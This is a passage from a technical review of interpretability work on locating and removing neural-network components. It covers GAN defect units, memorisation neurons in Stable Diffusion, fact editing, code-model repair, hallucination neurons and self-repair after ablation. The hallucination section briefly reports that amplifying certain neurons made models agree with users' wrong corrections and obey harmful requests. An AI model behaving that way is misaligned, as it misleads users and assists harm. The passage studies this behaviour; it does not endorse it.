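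They also automated the search. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, in which it was most active. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, ten were also on the hand-made list. Removing these 20 units gave an FID of 27.6, and removing the 30 units on either list gave 26.1.

The two lists shared only half their units, yet removing the units on either one repaired the images about equally well, and combining the lists added little. Either the ten shared units cause most of the damage, or the remaining units on the two lists draw overlapping defects. Removing only the shared ten would help distinguish these explanations.

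### Scoring units by their overlap with the defect

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, first counted how often Progressive GANs generate defective images. They labeled 38.71% of generated faces, 16.79% of churches and 40.91% of bedrooms as defective, using broad criteria that included bedrooms without a bed. The discriminator did not help find these images, because its scores for normal and defective ones overlapped heavily.

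They also found a weakness in ranking units by FID. The unit with the fifth-worst FID among the 512 in layer 6 of the church model seemed to produce natural content. They therefore compared each unit with the location of the defect.

For this they labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or defective and trained a classifier on them, along with some real photographs. A method called Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's decision. Applied to the decision "defective", it gives a rough mask of the fault without anyone having to draw one. Each unit then receives a defective score:

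defective score = (1/N) × sum over N defective images of |A ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|

M is the mask, and A is the area where the unit's activation is among its highest 0.5%. The score is the average overlap between M and A.

Like IoU, this score measures how well a unit overlaps the defect mask, not whether the unit causes the defect. The average also favours common defects. A unit that overlaps the mask by 0.5 in 4% of the defective images, and not at all in the others, scores 0.02. A unit that overlaps the mask by 0.05 in every image ranks higher, although removing that unit might repair nothing.

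### Where removing the top 20 failed

Tousi and colleagues set the 20 highest-scoring units in layer 6 to zero. Normal images barely changed, and a shadow over one church disappeared. But a hole in a church wall and a patch of faulty texture remained.

To find out why removing the 20 highest-scoring units had not repaired the texture error, the researchers collected the images that activated each unit most and averaged their feature maps to get one representative image per unit. Some of these images showed a clear subject and others only a blur. Several units shared the same defect, and the top 20 did not include all the units with the texture error. Removing 15 texture-error units picked by hand repaired the texture.

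This looks like the maximum network, in which one remaining neuron can produce the full output. But it would also happen if each of the 15 units added part of the texture and the top 20 included only a few of them. Removing smaller subsets of the 15 would distinguish the two explanations, because the fault would fade gradually if the units' contributions simply added up. The same difficulty arises with memorised images in diffusion models.

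Removing more units shrank a stain in the corner of one image but also degraded the trees and the church. The FID rose roughly exponentially with the number of units removed. At least some of the additional units removed must also have helped generate normal parts of the scene.

### Correcting one layer after another

Tousi and colleagues then replaced the single large intervention with many partial ones, a method they call sequential correction. In each early layer it weakens the highest-scoring units:

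new activation = λ × (1 − defective score) × activation

with the scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers chose λ = 0.9, the top 20% of units in each layer, and layer 6 as the last layer to adjust. A unit with a rescaled score of 1 falls silent, while one with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation.

The program computes a layer, weakens its units and then computes the next layer from the weakened values, so each correction also changes the layers after it. Suppose unit a has an activation of 10, and unit b in the next layer computes ReLU(0.8a − 3), which is 5. Both have a score of 0.5. Weakening a to 4.5 lowers b to 0.6, and b's own correction then lowers it to 0.27. Scaling b's original value would have given 2.25. A correction that suits one layer alone can therefore be too strong when several earlier layers have also been corrected.

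The algorithm accounts for changes in a unit's activation in this way, but not for changes in what the unit does. Its defective scores come from the unmodified generator, and a unit that overlapped with a defect in that generator's images may do something else once the earlier layers have changed.

Tousi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 defective images from each model. Lower FID is better:

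| | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images, uncorrected | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID removed | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective scores removed | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Sequential correction closed about 94% of the gap to normal images for churches, 64% for bedrooms and only 23% for faces. Removing the units with the worst FID had worked well on another model, but on faces it did more harm than removing random units.

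Sequential correction acts on more layers than the single-layer method and weakens units instead of silencing them, so its advantage can't be attributed to ordering alone. A fair test of ordering would weaken the same units by the same amounts, but fix every later value in advance from the original run.

Human raters checked 500 corrected images per model. They now considered 53.0% of the faces, 54.5% of the churches and 46.8% of the bedrooms normal, and saw some improvement in 96.0%, 86.1% and 95.5% respectively. The faces did as well as the bedrooms in these ratings, although their FID changed little. Unlike the raters, FID does not assess images individually.

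Some corrections changed more than the defect. Glasses disappeared from faces when the defect was in the background, one face turned to a different angle, and one church changed its structure. Tousi and colleagues attribute the loss of the glasses to unwanted features in their classifier. They attribute the changes in outline to averaging scores over many images, which produces the same list of units for every image. In a local variant, they replaced the fixed factor with each image's own mask, which reduced changes outside the masked area.

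The method had to change for newer generators such as StyleGAN2, whose convolution weights differ from image to image, so Tousi and colleagues scored the units separately for each image. On 100 defective faces, the FID fell by about 4%, from 117.91 to 113.08, which is about the same percentage drop as for the Progressive GAN's faces.

### Finding defects without labels

Labels and a classifier take work to produce, so the KAIST group looked for signs of a defect directly in the activations. The group's studies use "neuron" to mean one position in a feature map, so a unit with a 16 × 16 map counts as 256 neurons.

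In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) observe that neurons in defective areas are often active only for a narrow range of inputs. To measure this, they vary the generator's random input numbers one at a time and record where a neuron's activation reaches zero. From these points they estimate how sharply the activation peaks around the current image. They suspect that the discriminator's feedback shrinks a harmful neuron's active range during training without always eliminating it, but say the full explanation remains open.

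The measure was quite good at finding defective images. Jeong and colleagues used a realism score, which compares a generated image with similar real ones, to test it on seven models. In all but the horse model, the images with the sharpest peaks scored as less realistic than those with the flattest.

The measure was less reliable for repairing images than for identifying bad ones. Weakening the 100 units per layer with the sharpest peaks raised the realism score in five models, though by only 0.001 for horses. In the Progressive GANs, the score fell from 1.017 to 1.002 for bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches.

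Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, used an even simpler sign, how often a neuron is active. They estimated this rate from 30,000 generated images and set to zero any active neuron whose rate was 30% or less, again one layer after another. In StyleGAN2 faces, doing this in layers 0, 1 and 3 removed distorted hands and a strange object on a chin. When they continued into higher layers, most of the background disappeared and the hairstyle changed.

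The FID for 1,300 defective faces followed the same pattern. Removing rarely active neurons from layers 0, 1 and 3 lowered it from 48.9 to 29.6, but also removing them from layer 5 raised it to 39.2. In layer 0 alone, however, removing rarely active neurons gave an FID of 44.9, while removing a random 30% of the active neurons gave 43.5. The evidence for targeting rarely active neurons therefore comes from the later layers and from combining layers.

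Rarely active neurons are associated with variety as well as defects. The 2,000 generated faces with the largest number of rarely active neurons were less realistic than the 2,000 with the smallest number, but they covered more than twice as much of the variety in real photographs (a recall of 0.48 against 0.22). Removing these neurons to repair images therefore probably makes the images more ordinary as well as cleaner.

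### Evidence of influence between units

All these studies measured changes in the image, and only a few experiments also recorded changes in other units. In the most informative one, *GAN Dissection* switched on 20 door units at one position in layer 4 and measured how much the units in later layers changed, relative to each unit's usual magnitude. The average change in a layer increased with depth until layer 12. The effect on the last feature layer was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky.

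This shows that the door units influence later units and that the influence depends on the scene, but it does not explain why no door appears in the sky. The later units for doors may never reach their thresholds there, or units for sky may counteract them. Bau and colleagues left open which explanation is correct, and an engineer would need to know because removing the sky units would help only in the second case.

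Some Progressive GANs also normalise the values at each position across all units of a layer, which links those units the way normalisation links neurons in a transformer.

Choi and colleagues made a more direct observation, but for a single face. Many rarely active neurons in layer 5 were active around a defect on the chin. When the researchers removed rarely active neurons in layers 0, 1 and 3, the ones around the chin in layer 5 stopped being active, although the researchers had not yet removed any in layer 5. The neurons in the earlier layers had therefore been activating those in layer 5. Which individual neurons activated which is unknown, since the three earlier layers contain 172,032 neurons.

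The random removals also suggest that damage in successive layers compounds. Removing a random 30% of the active neurons changed the FID by −5.4 in layer 0, −4.4 in layer 1 and +6.5 in layer 3. These changes add up to −3.3, but removing neurons in all three layers at once raised the FID by 129.1. We can't infer much about any pair of neurons from the size of this discrepancy, because the removals were large and FID is not a linear scale.

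Measuring the influence of single units would have taken little computation. For one image, it would take 512 extra passes through a Progressive GAN to remove each unit in layer 4 in turn and record the effect on every later unit. Removing every pair of units in that layer would take another 130,816 passes, or about 22 minutes at a hundred passes a second. The 15 texture-error units alone form only 105 pairs.

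## Faults that remain after the located neurons are removed

Removing the 20 highest-scoring units of a GAN left a faulty texture in place because other units also produced it. The researchers could see this immediately in the image they were trying to repair. Failures in diffusion models can be harder to notice, because a repair can work on every prompt the engineers try and the fault can still return on a different input.

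The best-studied example is memorisation. Text-to-image diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost pixel for pixel, whatever random noise they start from. This is a serious problem if the image is private or under copyright. Memorisation is also convenient to study, because a copy is easier to recognise than a face that looks slightly wrong.

### Choosing what to remove

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons behind such copies in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator with public weights. They searched the cross-attention layers, through which the text prompt enters the network. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called the text embedding. The value layers inside cross-attention then turn this embedding into the information that the image positions receive. NeMo's neurons are the outputs of these value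 layers. Unlike the MLP neurons of a language model, they don't have a nonlinearity of their own.

NeMo tests for copying by running a single denoising step from several noise samples and comparing the results. A memorised prompt tends to produce the same picture from any starting noise, so NeMo treats a prompt as memorised if its results are much more alike than those from ordinary prompts.

The program then looks for neurons with unusual activations:

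z = (activation on the memorised prompt − mean on ordinary prompts) / standard deviation on ordinary prompts

A neuron that averages 0.4 on ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and reaches 1.0 on the memorised one has a z of 6. The program switches off every neuron whose z is above 5 or below −5, then lowers this limit by 0.25 at a time until the copying stops. As it lowers the limit, it also switches off the neurons with the largest activations in each layer, because a neuron that varies a lot on ordinary prompts can be very active and still have a small z.

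Next it tests the candidates by switching them back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one, while the others stay off. It drops those that do not bring the copying back. This reduced the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4 for prompts that reproduce a training image exactly, and from 674.5 to 21 for prompts that reproduce only part of one.

Removing the resulting small set of neurons is enough to stop the copying, but the set may leave out other neurons that the copying depends on. In the product network from the first section, where the output needs both neurons, the program would switch the first one back on and, because there would still be no output, drop it from the set. It would keep only the second, although the first is just as necessary. In the maximum network, it would keep both.

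The selection left only one neuron for 28 prompts, and five or fewer for two thirds of the exact copies. Removing the selected neurons lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Removing random neurons from the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Switching off even 750 neurons barely changed image quality on ordinary prompts. Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that a few neurons, or even one, can be responsible for memorising an image. They added that these neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out.

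Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, removed individual weights instead. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, and applied it to the weights that lead out of the neurons in Stable Diffusion's MLP blocks:

score of a weight = |weight| × √(sum of its neuron's squared activations over the prompts)

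A weight of 0.5 whose neuron has activations of 3 and 4 on two memorised prompts has a score of 0.5 × √(3² + 4²) = 2.5. If the activation on an empty prompt is 1, the score for two copies of the empty prompt is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The method deletes a weight if its score on the memorised prompts is in the top 1% among the weights that feed the same output and exceeds its score on the empty prompt. Because the weight is the same in both scores, comparing them only shows whether the neuron is more active on the memorised prompts, and the formula does not measure the weight's effect on the image.

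Chavhan and colleagues used sets of ten memorised prompts to choose which weights to prune, then tested each pruned model on the other 490 prompts. Copying fell for every set, and the weights chosen from different sets overlapped heavily. The researchers concluded that memorisation is located in one small and possibly unique part of the model.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

An engineer who calls a neuron responsible for a fault could mean any of these:

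- the neuron is active during the fault
- the fault needs the neuron on the inputs tested
- the fault needs the neuron on every input that can produce it

NeMo's z and the Wanda score are evidence only of unusual activity. The removal experiments tested whether neurons or weights were needed on particular inputs, in most cases by removing whole groups of them. The new prompts that Chavhan and colleagues used were the usual prompts for other memorised images. Neither study checked whether a different input could make the pruned model produce an image that the image's usual prompt no longer produced.

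The difference between the last two claims matters even in a tiny network. Suppose a fault appears whenever neuron a or neuron b is active, and one prompt activates only a while another activates only b. Removing a eliminates the fault on the first prompt, and every test on that prompt will show that the fault needed a. The second prompt still produces the fault, even if no later component compensates for the removal.

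No finite number of tests can prove that a fault needs a neuron on every input, but a single counterexample can refute it.

### Other inputs bring the images back

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, found many counterexamples. The team consists of NeMo's five authors and Antoni Kowalczuk. They pruned Stable Diffusion with both methods, then gave it other text embeddings in place of the original prompts. An image counted as still memorised if at least one of ten generated pictures had a similarity above 0.7 to it. For v1.4 they started from 500 known memorised prompts and concentrated on the exact copies. The share of images still memorised was:

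| | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Stable Diffusion v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning, original prompts | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| After NeMo, original prompts | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| After NeMo, other embeddings | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| After Wanda-based pruning, original prompts | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After Wanda-based pruning, other embeddings | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated the test on training images that the model had not memorised, to check whether a suitable embedding could make it generate any picture at all. The average similarity to the targets rose from 0.17 to 0.48, but the share of copies was 0.00, compared with 0.99 for memorised images. The control depends on limiting the search for embeddings, because a search more than ten times as long could reproduce arbitrary images too. Within the limit they set, though, the difference is hard to explain unless the pruned model still holds the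 memorised images.

They go further and argue that memorisation isn't local at all. One reason is that a hundred embeddings that all reproduced the same image were further apart than the embeddings of a hundred unrelated prompts. The activations they produced also varied about as much as the activations for a hundred different memorised images.

Third, both pruning methods selected different weights depending on the starting embedding, even for the same image. For the Wanda-based method, the overlap between two selections (intersection over union) was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's overlap was higher, above 0.8 in every layer except the first, but NeMo selects nothing in three of the seven layers, and the study counts two empty selections as perfect agreement. For both methods, selections for the same image overlapped about as much as selections for different images.

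This is strong evidence that the model does not store the images in the removed neurons and weights, but weaker evidence that it does not store them in any small set of components. A value layer is a linear function of the text embedding, so embeddings that are far apart will usually produce different activations there. Kowalczuk and colleagues found similar differences in the network's other layers, but they compared activations only at the first denoising step. All these inputs could still lead to the same small set of components at a later step.

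More aggressive pruning did not help much. Repeating NeMo on the new embeddings left the model vulnerable to other embeddings. Deleting 10% of the weights instead of 1% with the Wanda-based method removed the images but substantially damaged the model's other output.

Fine-tuning the whole model prevented the recovery of most memorised images. For each one, Kowalczuk and colleagues took the embeddings that had reproduced it and trained the model to generate similar images from them instead of copies. They mixed in ordinary training images to preserve the model's general ability. After five passes through the data, embeddings not used in this training recovered only 2% of the memorised images in v1.4 and 6% in v2.0. The FID of v1.4 improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. An existing method for making a model forget a single image left 39% recoverable in v1.4, and two methods for removing whole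 concepts left nearly all of them recoverable.

The similar pictures came from pruned models, so pruning was still useful as a source of training data. The final test used the same kind of search that had supplied the training embeddings, so a different kind of search might find more.

Both models are old. Version 1.4 is the only one with a large public list of memorised prompts, and newer generators memorise less because they train on data with fewer duplicates. Even v2.0 is a marginal case, since Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorised prompts in it, although the later study identified some by filtering a published list.

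### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, an earlier study of language models, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether knowing where a model stores a fact shows an engineer where to change it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could state correctly.

The study located facts with Causal Tracing, a form of patching. The experimenter adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", which makes the model less likely to answer "France", then restores the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at one token and measures what fraction of the lost probability returns. If the noise lowers the probability of "France" from 0.90 to 0.10 and the restoration raises it to 0.50, the tracing effect is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5.

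The experiments used ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting weights in one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Each edit's score was the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. If tracing finds the right place to edit, editing a layer should work best for the facts with a strong tracing effect there.

A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

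There was little variation in edit success to explain, since ROME achieved on average over 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. Tracing partly predicted success when the edit imitated the tracing experiment, with a noised subject and the true answer as the goal. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

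Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. An edit can add a direction to this sum that outweighs the old answer, wherever the old answer comes from, so a successful edit is not evidence that the fault depended on the edited weights. Causal Tracing doesn't test for this dependence either. It tests whether restoring a few layers is sufficient to bring an answer back on one prompt, and restoring other layers might also be sufficient.

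### Repairing a few neurons in code models

Engineers can also change what a neuron writes instead of silencing it. In *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed STAR, a method for language models that write code. They use "neuron" to mean a vector in the MLP block's second weight matrix, here called a write vector. They define a failure as a step at which the most probable next token is wrong.

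STAR ranks neurons by combining their activation and gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the activation). It then calculates how the write vectors must change to move the final stream away from the wrong token and towards the right one. This calculation determines the size of each adjustment, and the gradient determines its sign.

On short Python tasks, repairing failures one at a time with STAR raised CodeLlama-7B's share of correct tokens from 76.6% to 94.7%, measured on the same examples used for the repairs. Gu and colleagues measured side effects on a separate benchmark. After each repair, they recorded how far the probabilities moved on nine other prompts with the same right answer, where a change is desirable, and on 14 unrelated prompts, where any change is an unwanted side effect. The table gives the score for related prompts (generalisation), followed by the score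 for unrelated ones (specificity), and higher is better for both.

| | CodeLlama-7B | StarCoder2-7B | OpenCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINT, an earlier method that patches one neuron at a time | 0.007 / 0.993 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.001 / 1.000 |
| STAR limited to a small number of neurons | 0.011 / 0.987 | 0.017 / 0.978 | 0.006 / 0.996 |
| STAR | 0.925 / 0.114 | 0.929 / 0.683 | 0.378 / 0.891 |
| Ordinary gradient descent on all the write vectors | 0.988 / 0.039 | 0.959 / 0.336 | 0.904 / 0.525 |

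Repairing very few neurons left unrelated prompts unaffected but had little effect on other prompts with the same correct answer. The broader repairs did affect those prompts, but they also affected unrelated prompts almost as much, especially in CodeLlama. The StarCoder2 results show that a better balance is possible. The scores measure how far probabilities moved, not how many answers became right or wrong.

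In one example, StarCoder2 wrote "script" instead of "job" in a command that submits a job to several computers. A series of single repairs with STAR fixed this error but introduced another earlier in the same line, where the model now wrote "job" instead of "nodes".

STAR's ranking shows which neurons are active during a failure and where a change would help. STAR never removes a neuron, so its results don't show whether the failure depends on any of them. The first two rows of the table suggest that changing a few neurons often fixes the output for one prompt and little else.

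### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied hallucination, in which a language model gives a plausible but false answer. They asked six models each trivia question ten times, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly. For each neuron, they measured the length of the vector it writes relative to the length of the whole MLP output. They trained a classifier to predict false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The H-neurons are the neurons with positive weights. They make up fewer than one in a thousand neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B has about nine.

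Those nine H-neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, their accuracy was 43.1%, lower than the random neurons' 50.6%. In the other five models, the H-neurons did better than random neurons on this test as well.

So far this shows only that the neurons are active during the fault. To test whether they cause it, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, followed misleading text, agreed with users who wrongly corrected them and obeyed harmful requests. The trend was not always smooth, and the researchers concluded that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination. None of the four tests measured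 false answers to ordinary factual questions, so whether the original fault depends on these neurons remained unclear.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and the prediction held up. In Gemma, nine of the 348,160 neurons were enough to rank a false trivia answer above a true one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

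The choice of neurons was much less reliable. Across three question sets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and searched again, the overlap between selections averaged 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the question set. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets.

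The penalty explains much of this. If two neurons always make the same contribution, weights of 2 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 1. The penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, which gives 2 in both cases, so which neuron the classifier keeps depends on small chance variations in the data. A penalty on squared weights would be 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it is lower when the weight is spread across both neurons. When Cavus and colleagues switched to a penalty on squared weights, at most a quarter of the selected neurons still ranked near the top.

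Different neurons can evidently carry much the same signal. No neuron selected on a set of web questions was also selected on biomedical questions, yet the web classifier ranked biomedical answers correctly 81% of the time.

Silencing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. The differences are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues see them as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if hallucinations depended on these neurons, accuracy should stay the same or rise. One possible explanation is that the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that guessed less and refused more would then lose accuracy while hallucinating less, and the published scores don't separate refusals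 from other wrong answers.

As a stricter comparison, Cavus and colleagues propose silencing neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but they have not yet done so. If silencing those neurons changes the answers just as much, the selected neurons have no special role and are only examples from a larger group.

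## How the rest of the network responds when a component is removed

Silencing the neurons associated with hallucination lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia by only 2.4 percentage points. The neurons may contribute little, or they may contribute a lot and later parts of the network made up for most of the loss. An experimenter can't tell which is true from the final output alone.

### Deleting neurons from image classifiers

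Early deletion experiments looked only at the final output. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes how a team at DeepMind deleted neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups, and measured how much performance fell. The approach came from neuroscience, where researchers study what a brain can no longer do after damage.

Many researchers had concentrated on neurons with an obvious meaning, such as those active only for pictures of cats. The team found little relationship between how selective a neuron was and how much deleting it reduced the network's performance. When they deleted larger groups of neurons, performance fell much less in networks that could classify new images than in those that had only memorised their training images.

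Morcos and Barrett concluded that individual neurons may matter much less than they appear to. But the change in performance after a deletion is a total effect, which includes any change in what the remaining neurons do. A network might still perform well because many neurons were already doing the same work, or because some neurons contributed differently once others were gone. To separate these cases, researchers have to measure the remaining neurons before and after the deletion.

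### Removing a layer

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how a language model responds when a whole layer is removed. The model had 7 billion parameters and was built and trained like DeepMind's Chinchilla. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), they removed one attention or MLP layer at the last token by resample ablation. They used 15 different replacements for each removal because single replacements gave noisy results.

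Each layer's direct and total effects were measured on the logit of the token to which the intact model assigns the highest probability. The direct effect here is the amount the layer's own output adds to this logit, with normalisation held fixed.

Removing a layer takes away its direct effect and also disturbs the input of every later layer, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. They therefore computed the direct effect of every later layer twice, once in the intact model and once after the removal:

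compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after − direct effect before)

In a hypothetical network, removing a layer with a direct effect of 2 on a logit raises a later attention layer's direct effect from 0.5 to 1.3 and a later MLP layer's from −1.0 to −0.4. These increases compensate for 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 of the loss, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.

Both kinds of change occurred in the real model. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed considerably more than before, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that regrew lost heads. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, which the researchers call erasure. After the attention layer that promoted the token was removed, these MLP layers lowered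 its logit less.

For removals in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was incomplete at every layer past 13. Changes in attention contributed more after early removals, but at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers that erased less.

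It is unclear why a network would learn to compensate for a missing layer, since no layer goes missing in normal use. Wang and colleagues, who had earlier found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. But the model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

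Two toy mechanisms would hide the effect of removing a component. In one, a later component always subtracts what an earlier one adds, so removing the earlier one also ends the subtraction. In the other, a later component outputs zero while the earlier one works normally and takes over completely when it doesn't. The later component follows the same rule throughout in the first mechanism, but switches on only after the removal in the second. Comparing only the intact model with the ablated one can't easily distinguish the two, because in both, the later component contributes more after the removal.

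### Removing an attention head

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and the response to it might be larger or cruder than the response to a smaller loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead. They also used ordinary training text in place of factual prompts, typically a million tokens per model. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

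In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is the actual change minus the expected change, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This definition counts anything that offsets the loss as repair, whatever the cause.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, at least on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, but the amount varied widely. For the same head, later components might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the result of removing them. Rushing and Nanda called the process noisy and thought it unlikely to have a single explanation or to follow simple rules.

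They did identify two mechanisms. One is normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the size before the removal and S′ the size after it. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A change of 2% in the scale has offset more than half of the loss, although no later head or neuron has done anything differently.

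The clearest case was a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. This model runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after that head. Zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping to predict that token. How often the residual stream shrank depended on the type of ablation. For another head in the same layer, it shrank on about 91% of the tokens studied with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

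Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalisation at around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one passage and as a share of the self-repair in another. For the head in their example, normalisation would contribute 0.15 (half of the repair) on the first reading and 0.09 on the second. They recommend treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

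The other mechanism involves individual neurons in the last MLP layer. After removing a head just before that layer in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked for the neuron that offset most of the loss on each token. Usually this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less, like the erasing MLP layers in the Hydra study. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, offset at least a tenth of a removed head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied.

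The neuron that responded most usually differed from token to token. After the head was removed from Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons, perhaps 40% of the layer, changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out. There is therefore no single short list of neurons that will respond when a given head is removed.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a draft of the answer held in the stream. The first head able to do a job does it and leaves a signal in the stream that the job is done. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. Some evidence from GPT-2 small fits this hypothesis. Heads that look like backups on one task do the same work as the main heads on other text, and they start doing it on the original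 task if they receive the stream that the main heads normally read. But heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis would cover some heads at best.

### Changing one neuron by measured amounts

In an October 2026 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components compensate through a fixed response that was present before the ablation. To show this, they changed single neurons gradually instead of removing them. They reject the view that self-repair has no single explanation.

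Their statements come in pairs that are identical except for one claimed fact, which is true in one and false in the other. They took the one or two neurons that matter most for each model's verdict, which they call the core, and set a core neuron to

activation = midpoint + dose × (normal value − partner's value)/2

where the partner is the other statement of the pair and the midpoint is the average of the two values. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. At 0 the neuron has the same value for both statements, so it carries no information about which one is true. At −1 it has the partner's value, which reverses its signal.

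Every ablation of such a neuron amounts to some dose. Take an invented core neuron with an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that the midpoint is 3:

| What the experimenter sets | Activation | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over a dataset, here 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Value from the true statement | 5 | +1 | −1 |
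| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Zero ablation, which is meant to remove a neuron's signal, here more than reverses the signal for the true statement and strengthens it for the false one. Mean ablation does better in this example, but the dose also depends on how far apart the two activations are. If they were 3.2 and 2.8 instead of 5 and 1, setting the neuron to 2.5 would give a dose of −2.5 for the true statement. In the real models, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

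At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions of later components to the verdict. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core neuron they had set to the same dose, and recorded how far the margin of the right answer over the wrong one fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one works against it. They found that, for doses between +1 and −1, a component's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

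E(dose) = own + gain × dose

The first term is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neuron. The gain says how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through this component, and in which direction. A component with a negative gain opposes the core, and one with a positive gain reinforces it. (Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights and relays.)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a later neuron has an own term of 0.5 and a gain of −2:

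| Dose | +1 (normal) | 0 (signal removed) | −1 (signal reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |

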